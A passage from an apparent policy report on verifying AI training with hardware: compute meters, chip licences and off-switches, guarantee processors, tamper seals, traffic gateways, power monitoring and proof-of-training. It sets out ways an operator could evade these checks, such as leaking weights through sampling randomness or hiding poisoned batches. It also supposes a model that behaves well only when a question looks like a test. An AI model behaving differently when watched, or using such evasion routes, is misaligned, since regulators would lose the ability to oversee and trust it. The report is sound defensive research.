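A chip can also count its own arithmetic. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its connections, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites. Their designers meant them for debugging, so firmware can read them easily but little protects them from tampering. A regulator could compare the total with an estimate based on the size of the model:

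training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter (here, the same as a weight) for each token. The chip multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

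The counter and the estimate will rarely match exactly. Developers often save memory by recomputing some results instead of storing them, which can raise the count by up to a third. Restarting a crashed run from an earlier point also adds operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate should include only the weights that handle each token. A modest discrepancy would therefore not show that Larkfield had lied, but Larkfield would have to explain a count ten times the declared figure.

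The total also reveals little about the model. Heron's 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have trained a model with 700 billion weights on about 16 trillion tokens, or one with 350 billion weights on about 32 trillion.

More importantly for alignment, a harmless run and a harmful run can produce the same reading. Suppose Larkfield trains Heron on sound medical advice. A rival uses the same code and the same number of tokens, but edits the examples so that the model always recommends the most expensive drug, even where a cheaper one is safer. Both runs multiply and add the same number of times, because multiplying by 0.5 and multiplying by −0.5 each count as one operation. The counters for memory, power and network traffic would also be almost the same. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals have distinguished AI training from other kinds of computing with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate,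 but both of these runs are training.

Regulators use computation anyway because it is a rough guide to capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heron would be above this threshold and the 70-billion-parameter model below it. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. For example, a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one, which gains much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

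Fine-tuning is an even greater problem for alignment. It typically takes less than 1% of the original training's computation, which for Heron would be less than 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifteenth of the EU threshold. The training meant to make Heron behave and the training that could undo it are both that small, so a rule that covered only large runs would miss the step that may matter most.

Somebody also has to add up the counts, because no single counter would show that Larkfield's chips were working on one model. Ansari describes a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, an openly released language model, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. To detect such a run, a meter would need to record which chips exchanged data as well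 as how much each one computed.

### Licences and off-switches

A chip that counts its computation can also enforce a limit on it. Under offline licensing, a regulator signs a licence that allows a chip to perform a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down, and slows or stops when the licence runs out. It does not need an internet connection, because its owner can deliver the licence by other means. In the version Ansari takes from RAND, a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal speed.

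At Heron's rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, each chip performs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week of training. If the regulator issued licences for that amount, Larkfield would need 14 rounds of licences to complete its 98-day run. Without licences, the run would take nearly 27 years at 1% speed.

A single licence check gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks on each chip. Every block controls some small, essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, and needs a licence of its own. The procedure has four steps:

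1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends this to the regulator.
2. The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, then adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie chose a switch that turns the chip off by default because a smuggled chip may have no internet connection, so a regulator could not send it an "off" signal.

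Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each renewal for 20,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would require 200 million signed licences, which computers could easily produce. Ansari's main doubt is about the size of the blocks, since experience with smartcards suggests that protecting the blocks against electrical attacks would make them larger.

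In August 2025 Nvidia called hardware tracking and disabling features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. This objection is stronger against off-switches than against pings, because a failed landmark cannot shut down a data centre. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the signing keys could license any chip, and that destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips. The proposed remedies include backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several parties sign together. Licences that last for days would give operators time to deal with a broken connection.

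The Chip Security Act does not go this far. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster originally planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Infobae writes that he intends to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before going online.

### The guarantee processor

An off-switch checks whether a chip has permission to work, regardless of the task. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would also take account of what the chip is doing. The guarantee processor described earlier, housed in an enclosure designed to reveal or respond to tampering, would apply agreed rules to the data entering and leaving the AI chip. In *Part II* of a three-part report on the proposal, Petrie and Aarne (2025) prefer to place this processor directly in the path of the data, for example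 by replacing the card that connects the AI chip to the network. The processor could then check the data even if the AI chip could not be trusted.

The rules could cover the amount of computation, the training data (identified by hash), properties of the model and the conditions of its use. The processor might also show that a chip had not done certain work, by accounting for all the computation it had done. Since the processors could communicate securely, a rule could apply to the whole cluster. For example, all 20,000 of Larkfield's chips might stop at a combined 10²⁶ FLOP unless enough governments signed an extension. A signed update could also change the rules on who must approve later updates.

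Petrie and colleagues, who made the proposal, were confident in 2024 that some version was feasible, but they warned that early versions might have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be. According to Ansari, they also thought fully automatic checking on the chip was unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

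The timetable is another problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for this decade. But they estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to build it into their designs, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the change would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding the processor to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker could separate the two more easily. Firmware changes would be faster still but would give weaker protection.

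Cost could also be an obstacle. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might accept an increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% to satisfy a regulation. Confidential computing, which checks far less, added 13% to training time in Asad and Grunseid's test with 16-bit numbers. Nobody has published a measurement of the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor.

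### Which rules a chip can apply

A chip can enforce a rule only if it can compute, from the information it has, whether somebody is complying. "Stop after 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations" meets this condition because the chip can count operations. So does "run only weights with the hash 7c1e…04". A rule about location meets it if a landmark supplies a measurement that the chip cannot make alone.

Rules about content are harder to enforce. A guarantee processor could reject any training file whose hash appears on a list of banned papers about pathogens, but a paper with one comma changed would get through. To catch the altered copy, the processor would need a program that recognises the subject, and such a program makes mistakes. Nobody knows how to write a program that reliably checks a rule such as "do not train a model that will deceive its users", and a faster or more secure chip would not solve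 that problem.

With a licence, as with the permits for models described earlier, the chip checks only a signature. The regulator must judge whether Heron is aligned from evidence such as test results, interviews with Larkfield's engineers or reports of harm to patients. Petrie says in a footnote that how authorities decide what to authorise is outside the scope of the paper, and suggests that the authorities might be national regulators or the parties to an international agreement. That is a reasonable limit for a paper about circuits, but deciding what to authorise is most of the work of requiring alignment.

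Petrie's licences are also for chips rather than models. The regulator signs a random number from a security block, and this number contains nothing about Heron. Larkfield could obtain a licence for Heron's training and then use the chips to train something else. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make each renewal depend on other evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this for existing chips, which would receive their next licence only after auditors had received evidence that recent work complied with the rules.

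Regular renewal would still let a regulator change its mind. Suppose testers find in the ninth week of training that Heron gives careful advice when a question looks like a test and careless advice otherwise. The regulator could withhold the tenth licence, and the chips would slow down within days whether or not Larkfield agreed. But if Larkfield had copied the unfinished weights to older chips without off-switches, Heron could keep running there. And if the testers were wrong, the regulator would have stopped a useful medical model and any other work on those chips.

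### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari's April 2026 survey graded 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. Some mechanisms appear more than once below because a simple version may be ready long before a secure one.

| Grade | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records; recognising AI training when customers cooperate; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing rules that rely on companies' reports |
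| Near-term (needs engineering but no fundamental research) | Recognising AI training when customers try to hide it; identity checks on customers; location by signal delay; chip registries; attestation with commercial products; limits on cluster networks outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment and factories |
| Needs research and development (plausible but without a working prototype) | FLOP metering on the chip; location checks built into hardware; attestation of workloads; attestation secure enough for governments; proof of training; FlexHEG claims; off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
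| Speculative | Control of training runs by several parties' signatures; network limits built into the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

These grades come from published literature rather than new tests, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one. Some grades may be too low. The grade for attesting workloads rests partly on the claim that confidential computing cannot cover several GPUs, but Nvidia's newer software makes this possible within a single server. Nvidia's wider use of Fleet Intelligence may also have brought location checks closer to everyday use since April.

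Most of the mechanisms governments could use now are probably records, inspections and legal controls, while nearly all of those that would have the chip itself measure, assess or block computation still seem to need research. None of the 20 mechanisms measures a model's goals. Workload attestation comes closest, because it could confirm that a safety test ran and what the result was. Ansari concludes that rules based only on training computation will eventually also need evaluations of models' capabilities or outputs.

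These mechanisms would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop an on-chip meter, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips had one. If work had begun when the survey appeared, such meters would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

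## Whether a chip's report can be trusted when its owner is the adversary

A signed report about a chip's software, location or computation has little value if the owner has extracted the chip's signing key or altered its circuits. Chip makers have had less reason to worry about this than a regulator would, because they designed enclaves to keep a cloud company from reading its customers' data. A cloud company is unlikely to take its own servers apart to spy on one customer, since it would lose the others if anyone found out.

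Under a safety requirement, the regulator has to treat the chips' owner as a possible rule-breaker. Larkfield holds the 20,000 chips in Oregon that the regulator wants to use as a source of evidence if Larkfield breaks the rules. Larkfield can keep the chips for years, take some apart in a laboratory, and wait for outside researchers to publish a flaw that nobody can repair.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research institute RAND, deals with an even harder case, treaties between rival states. A government that wanted to cheat could enlist the chip's designer, the factory, the cloud company and the users all at once. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews, and several of the computer security experts said this threat differs from those they usually consider.

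The strength of evidence needed depends on who might want to fake it. Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation states. A company such as Larkfield has money and skilled engineers, but a court can fine it and its employees can resign and talk. A smuggling ring cares less about fines but probably can't afford a chip laboratory. A state can afford the laboratory and protect its staff from prosecution. The same signed report might therefore satisfy a domestic regulator but do almost nothing to convince a rival government.

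### What one report takes for granted

According to Heron's software certificate, certain chips ran the weights with hash 7c1e…04. To believe this claim, the regulator has to make five assumptions about those chips.

The chip's design must be sound. If the designer works for the party under suspicion, the design could include a backdoor that makes the chip sign false reports. An inspector who compared the chip with its blueprints would find that they matched, because the backdoor would be in both. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to examine the blueprints as well as the chips.

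The factory must also have built what the designer drew. Verifiers can test this by stripping sample chips layer by layer and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the test destroys it, so most chips would go into service unexamined. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey in which Ilhan and others concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A conspirator at the factory would still risk discovery. Someone experienced in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally learn of any change to an existing design, because the process requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

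The private key must exist nowhere except inside the chip. Anyone who had a copy could sign a false report on an ordinary laptop, and the signature would be valid. Because each Nvidia GPU has its own key, one stolen key would let Larkfield impersonate only one GPU, and a regulator with a list of chips would notice if that GPU seemed to do the work of thousands. A chip maker that secretly kept a copy of every key could impersonate all of its chips.

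The firmware has to behave as its published version does, but a manufacturer colluding with the owner could sign a malicious version. Measuring the firmware may not expose this, because the firmware helps measure itself, and a malicious version could report the published version's hash. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers might have to scan the memory that stores the firmware.

Finally, the chip's report can be trusted only if nobody has tampered with the finished machine. Chipmakers promise the least about this condition. Nvidia, Intel and AMD all treat many physical attacks as outside the protection they offer. In October 2025, academic researchers reported that they had broken enclaves on current Intel and AMD server processors. They needed physical access to the machine to do so.

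If the regulator were 95% sure of each of the five assumptions, and they were independent, it could be only about 77% (0.95⁵) sure that all five were true. If one were false, the certificate could still be true, since Larkfield might be honest anyway. But the regulator would then be relying on Larkfield's honesty, which the chip's report was meant to replace.

### Seals, alarms and locks

A tamper-proof chip would keep an intruder out. A tamper-responding chip would detect the intrusion and react, typically by erasing its key so it could never sign another report. A tamper-evident chip would let the intruder in but show signs of the break-in afterwards, like the seal on a medicine bottle.

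In the FlexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor would share a protective enclosure with the AI chip it monitors. Ansari thinks this would be easier to harden than Petrie's off-switches, whose thousands of security blocks are spread across the chip with no single barrier around them. But an attacker who got through the enclosure could defeat every rule at once. The proposal recommends open-source circuitry for the root of trust inside the enclosure, which would at least let outsiders search it for flaws.

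An enclosure probably can't keep a state out of hardware that the state owns. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. The agency's seals and cameras can't stop a government from diverting uranium, but they make it likely that inspectors will find out. Similarly, the on-chip checks that Baker and colleagues propose need a secure boot process that nobody can disable without leaving evidence, while tamper-proofing would be helpful but not required. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips, and if a country refused to admit them, other countries could presume that it had something to hide, as they do with nuclear inspections.

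Whether random inspection works depends on how many chips somebody has altered. If a fraction p of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors examine k of them, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If Larkfield had altered 200 of its 20,000 chips, inspecting 300 at random would have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it had altered only 20, the chance would fall to 26%. Those 20 chips could still perform about 6.8 × 10²² FLOP in 98 days. That is a thousandth of the compute used to train Heron, but it could be enough to fine-tune away the model's good behaviour. Random inspections are therefore much better at exposing a large secret training run than a small one.

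Inspectors also discover a broken seal only after the break-in. That delay may be acceptable under a treaty, where the discovery could lead to sanctions, but an off-switch has to work while someone is trying to defeat it. The switch would need a tamper response as well as a seal, and a false alarm could then ruin a working chip.

### Why current chips fall short

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough for this purpose. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. One expert said that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a component dedicated to protecting cryptographic keys) they had got hold of. Phones are a more hopeful example, because publicly known methods of "jailbreaking" an iPhone now work only if its owner has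 not updated the operating system for several years.

Commercial incentives make the problem worse. Security often reduces speed, and an interviewee called it "very difficult" to convince hardware companies to accept the tradeoff. Nvidia's GPUs handle security on a processor that also performs other tasks rather than in a dedicated module. Hardware companies rarely invite leading security laboratories to attack their products. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the circuits themselves without replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

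They list several problems that researchers would have to solve first. Engineers need to develop simple, openly vetted circuits for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and chip makers need to adopt them. Verifiers need a way to check that a scanned chip matches its design code. Somebody also has to write system software that can identify a model's weights and training data even if the owner disguises them.

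Disguised data would be a problem even for a chip with perfect security. Larkfield would have to label which parts of memory held weights and which held training data, and software on the chip would have to check the labels. A forbidden model could leave the cluster inside a file that looked harmless. Baker and colleagues think on-chip verification may become feasible in the longer term, after states have started with methods that are closer to ready.

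In the meantime they recommend redundancy. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others.

| Layer | What the verifier would rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of code and data | The owner, designer or factory may have compromised the chip |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chip |
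| Physical sensors | Power use and other signals that should fit the declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report a violation | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Employees whose answers reveal a violation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

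The layers that rely on people need no new hardware, so states could introduce them soonest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Any of them might notice a violation. To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that all employees regularly visit a building the verifier controls, each for the same length of time, so that the company could not tell who had talked. Relying on informants would become less effective if AI systems took over more of the engineers' work, because fewer people would know what the company was doing.

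An owner who wants to cheat needs only one gap, so the layers of verification must together expose false claims about declared work, undeclared work in known data centres, and undeclared data centres, which a signed report from a chip elsewhere cannot reveal.

### Watching the cables

With separate monitoring devices, the verifier would not have to trust the chips, but both sides would then argue about who should build the devices. Larkfield would suspect that a device built by the regulator was copying Heron's weights, and the regulator would suspect that a device built by Larkfield was leaving things out of its reports.

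Taps on the connections between individual chips would reveal the most, but those connections carry around a terabyte a second, enough to fill an ordinary hard drive almost at once. The June 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues, in which the auditor receives only hashes, avoids this by tapping only the data centre's outside cables. All traffic passes through a gateway in which no single processor needs the trust of both sides:

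1. Larkfield's device and the regulator's device each commit to a random number before seeing the other's. Combining the two numbers gives a result that neither side could have chosen.
2. The gateway writes these combined numbers into parts of each data packet's header that the sender could otherwise fill freely, so that nobody can hide a message there.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a code.
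4. The regulator's processor hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes out along an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which simply divides the light, gives Larkfield a copy, so that Larkfield can confirm that only the correct hashes have left the building.

The formula for inspecting chips also applies when the regulator picks hashes at random and demands the original data. If Larkfield had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such demands would have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record, no matter how much traffic had passed through the gateway.

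Larkfield could still smuggle information out inside Heron's answers. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and because of small rounding differences, a replay cannot always reproduce its choices exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Larkfield's 20,000 chips would need about 23 days on the same assumptions. Larkfield could also encode information in faked hardware failures, but only about a kilobit a day.

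Making every calculation exactly repeatable would fix this, because the replay would then expose any altered word. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 as evidence that exact repeatability is practical in a large commercial model.

Nobody has yet built the gateway. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at that speed, so the gap is due more to the simulation than to the design. It would be harder to ensure that data can leave only through the gateway. Inspectors would have to rule out hidden radio transmitters and signals sent through the power supply, in a building that Larkfield controls.

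Even a perfect gateway would miss any computation whose results stayed in the building, so Larkfield could secretly train a second model and keep it there for months. Like attestation, the gateway also wouldn't reveal a fault in the declared model, because the replay would reproduce any deceptive answer exactly.

### Reading the electric current

Power meters could help to find computations that never leave the building. One method that Baker and colleagues describe compares the time the chips spent working with the time the declared work should have taken:

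chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Larkfield's 20,000 chips ran for 98 days, or 47 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and ran at 40% utilisation, Heron's 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP account for all 47 million chip-hours.

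But if the regulator thinks Larkfield could have reached 50%, only 38 million chip-hours are explained. Larkfield may have written inefficient software, or it may have spent the other 9 million on a secret run of about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The regulator could not tell which from the meters alone, so it would need to look more closely at what the chips were doing.

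The pattern of a chip's current over time gives more detail than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an Nvidia H200. A probe clamped to the GPU's supply recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU sat idle, ran a small language model, trained it or did unrelated work. Software learned the patterns of the declared work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) without any examples of training, then flagged any five-second window that looked different.

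The software flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with ordinary use or running the two side by side. In a continuous test, the software raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

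It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce nearly 2,300 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of the test, so the rate in a busy data centre could be very different. Inspectors would need to know that rate before deciding how many alarms to investigate.

Earlier work instead used software that learned from labelled examples to recognise training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy this way from a GPU's current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% from the GPU's own sensors. Detection was less reliable when the training was low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and was disguised by mixing it with other work. It fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, although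 a further test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98%. Kimpson did not test this disguise, which is a significant gap because fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

Learning only from declared work has its own weakness, because the verifier must record this work on the operator's chip. If inspectors forget to record something, they will probably notice. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Secret training during the recordings is more dangerous, because the monitor can learn to treat it as normal. In one test, after 90 seconds of training were added to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected one disguised run. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple check would have suggested that it was working.

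Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and test the monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible. But the results come from one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, and the operator in the experiment did not adjust the disguises to beat the monitor. Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs, and an operator with many models and customers would have much more work to declare.

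An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor reacted the same way to unrelated computing and to a training run that discarded every change to the weights, so it cannot show that a new model exists. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence about which model is running. Kimpson used the same small model throughout, so the test does not show whether the current would change if Larkfield replaced Heron with a harmful model of the same size. A large change seems unlikely, for the same reason that a chip's counters cannot distinguish harmless from harmful training.

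## Training records: whether hardware can prove how a model was made

Counters and power meters give much the same readings for a harmless training run and a harmful one of the same size. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early plan for monitoring AI chips, observed that the two runs differ in their data or code. Heron's third certificate covers both. It states that training code b20d…, applied to dataset 91fa… from random starting weights, produced weights 7c1e…04.

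### What the certificate claims

Training is a long series of updates. For each one, the code takes the current weights, a batch of data and the optimiser state (mainly running averages of earlier changes), and computes what comes next:

(next weights, next state) = code(weights, state, batch)

The certificate is true if the run began from the declared weights, every update used the declared code on a declared batch, each update started where the previous one ended, and the last one produced 7c1e…04. Cryptographic proofs of training usually establish nearly the same thing. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes these proofs as showing that the trainer reached the final model step by step from the training data and a random seed.

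The certificate also implies that nothing else went into Heron, which is harder to prove. Suppose Larkfield trained Heron on every declared batch, then added an undeclared one that taught it to recommend the company's own painkiller. Larkfield's statements about the declared data would all still be true.

Larkfield could also hide a finished model in the supposedly random starting weights, or hide training examples in the code. If both sides choose the random number that generates the starting weights, as they do in the gateway design, Larkfield cannot prepare those weights in advance. To keep examples out of the code, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) limits the code's length, so that in practice whatever the model learns has to come from the data.

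### Replaying part of the run

The most direct check is to repeat some of the training. In proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, the trainer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. A verifier restores a checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that later work showed an adversary could forge these records with fewer resources than honest training requires.

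SciCheck is a recent version for scientific research. The trainer must post a hash of its checkpoints before segments are randomly chosen for the verifier to replay. The verifier also trains a model of its own and compares statistics from the two runs. In its developers' tests, fabricated runs that copied statistics from real ones looked no more suspicious than honest runs, and only replaying exposed them. But the tested models had at most 500,000 weights, so if Heron has 700 billion, it is more than a million times larger.

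Shavit's plan would move part of the log into the chip, where the trainer has less control over it:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. Larkfield keeps a training transcript for every model, containing the data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and Larkfield matches the hash of each snapshot to a transcript.
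4. The two sides replay parts of the transcript together to confirm that the training it describes would have produced the snapshot.

With these snapshots, Larkfield would have to fake a transcript that passed through weights the chip had already logged, which is harder than inventing one from nothing. Inspectors could then check rules about the data, or about the share of training that used a particular method. But they would have to trust the firmware and the chip's key, which is hard when Larkfield owns the chip. Shavit presented a design with open problems rather than a working system, so its overhead has not been measured.

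### Why an honest replay gives a different answer

A replay on a different kind of GPU will usually not match the original exactly, because chips round their results and different kinds may add numbers in a different order. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

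A GPU splits each large sum among many small circuits, and different GPUs split it differently. An honest replay of training on a different GPU therefore produces slightly different weights, even when both chips work correctly. Each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so the difference can grow.

One remedy is to make every chip add numbers in the same order, but this can require much more computation. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, which adds 14.3% to the computation, with an exactly repeatable one that adds 4.75 times as much, or about 68%. DeepSeek's repeatable software, mentioned earlier, suggests that a system designed for repeatability may need less extra computation.

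OVIG accepts small differences instead. Su and colleagues built it for organisations that pay an outside company to fine-tune a model:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, data, code and settings. It also runs some of the training on different GPUs, measures how much the gradients (the numbers that determine how each weight changes) differ between them, and sets a limit from the results.
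2. The company trains the model, saves the weights and optimiser state at intervals, and posts hashes of them on a blockchain.
3. A committee replays randomly chosen intervals and checks whether the gradients differ by more than the limit.
4. The company is paid only if every chosen interval passes, and it can lose a deposit if one fails.

Su and colleagues tested OVIG on language, vision and image-generating models. It detected every attack they tried, including attacks by an adversary who knew the limit and tried to change the model without exceeding it. Three earlier checks, including proof-of-learning, each missed at least one of these attacks. In the tests, OVIG rejected honest work at most 1.1% of the time.

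These results hold only if most of the committee is honest and whoever sets the limit is honest too. OVIG does not keep the data private during a dispute, so Larkfield could hardly use it with patient records. Su and colleagues also say that it targets only "gradient-visible" deviations, so changes within the limit pass.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, call the gap between honest replays an attack surface. As a simplified example, suppose each of 100,000 updates may differ from its replay by one unit. Ordinary rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel, so they add up to about √100,000, or 316 units. Deliberate changes that all push the same way could add up to 100,000 units without any single change exceeding the tolerance. Ge and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the small discrepancies they find and limit both the total and each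 discrepancy.

### Replaying at once, on the same machine

Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, largely avoids differences between chips by replaying an update immediately on the machine that produced it. They want to make machine-learning papers easier to trust, but a regulator has much the same problem as a sceptical reader. Their system works as follows:

1. The trainer declares the code for an update, and the system saves a compiled copy that cannot draw on anything outside its declared inputs.
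2. At every update, the system records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after.
3. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can later remove or reorder an update.
4. Only after recording an update does it draw a random number, which gives that update a 1% chance of being replayed.
5. A verifier checks the chain of records and confirms that the finished model matches it.

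Computing the fingerprint of the weights takes so little processing that it can be done at every update, which removes the main overhead of proof-of-learning. The weights are combined in fixed, randomly chosen proportions, and the results are hashed. A trainer who wants to swap in different weights between two updates must find a change that leaves all these combinations the same. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier for other checks to find. They also tried to optimise a model to evade the fingerprint, but every meaningful change still showed up in it.

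The records can also help show that a particular text was absent from the training data. The system hashes every fixed-length run of tokens, and a verifier can search these hashes for passages from a banned paper. This would support the last line of Heron's certificate, about the papers on pathogens, although, like any search of hashes, it would miss a paraphrase.

The largest model in the tests had 2.02 billion weights and trained on two GPUs. Liu and Sharma call this the first such demonstration on a billion-weight language model at a practical cost.

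Because the trainer's own computer does the replaying, the trainer could try to fake the result. Liu and Sharma's mathematical guarantees depend on a cryptographic proof to protect the program that signs the records. Their fast version instead uses scrambled code that they assume the trainer cannot imitate, extract or alter. That may be enough to deter a researcher from exaggerating results, but it is a weak reason to trust a company with a large engineering staff. A secure enclave could run the signing program instead, but a verifier would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer rather than the scrambled code.

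### How many segments to check

All these methods save effort by checking only a sample, so the formula for inspecting chips also applies to segments of training. Suppose Larkfield divides Heron's 98-day run into 100,000 segments, each of which took the whole cluster about 85 seconds. If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Replaying those 300 would take the cluster only about seven hours.

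If only one of the 100,000 segments is false, the same 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it, because the chance equals the share of the run that the regulator replays. To reach 95%, the regulator would have to replay 95,000 segments, which would take the cluster 93 days.

Longer segments would not help, because each replay would take longer. But they would reduce the number of checkpoints Larkfield had to store, which matters because checkpoints are large. A checkpoint for a model with 700 billion weights takes about 8.4 terabytes if each weight and its two running averages occupy four bytes apiece, so a hundred thousand checkpoints would fill about 840 petabytes. In OVIG, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 updates instead of every update reduced storage almost 2,000-fold.

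Even a small deviation is a serious danger for alignment, because a small amount of data can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Liu and Sharma cite work by Souly and others which found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples. If that holds as datasets grow, the falsified share of a frontier run shrinks towards the level that sampling misses.

Liu and Sharma nevertheless report that their system, while replaying 1% of updates, detected almost every attack large enough to count as effective poisoning. The detection rate was high because they spread the poisoned examples evenly over the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the system has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, but only about a 10% chance if there are ten, and 1% if there is one. A trainer who put all the undeclared examples into a single batch would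 therefore probably escape detection, although the examples might not have the same effect on the model.

### Training inside an enclave

An enclave could cover every update instead of a sample. It would work like the attested loader described earlier, except that the program would hash the dataset and the starting weights, train the model, and hash the result. The CPU's signed report would contain all three hashes. If the enclave is secure, Larkfield cannot secretly add another batch.

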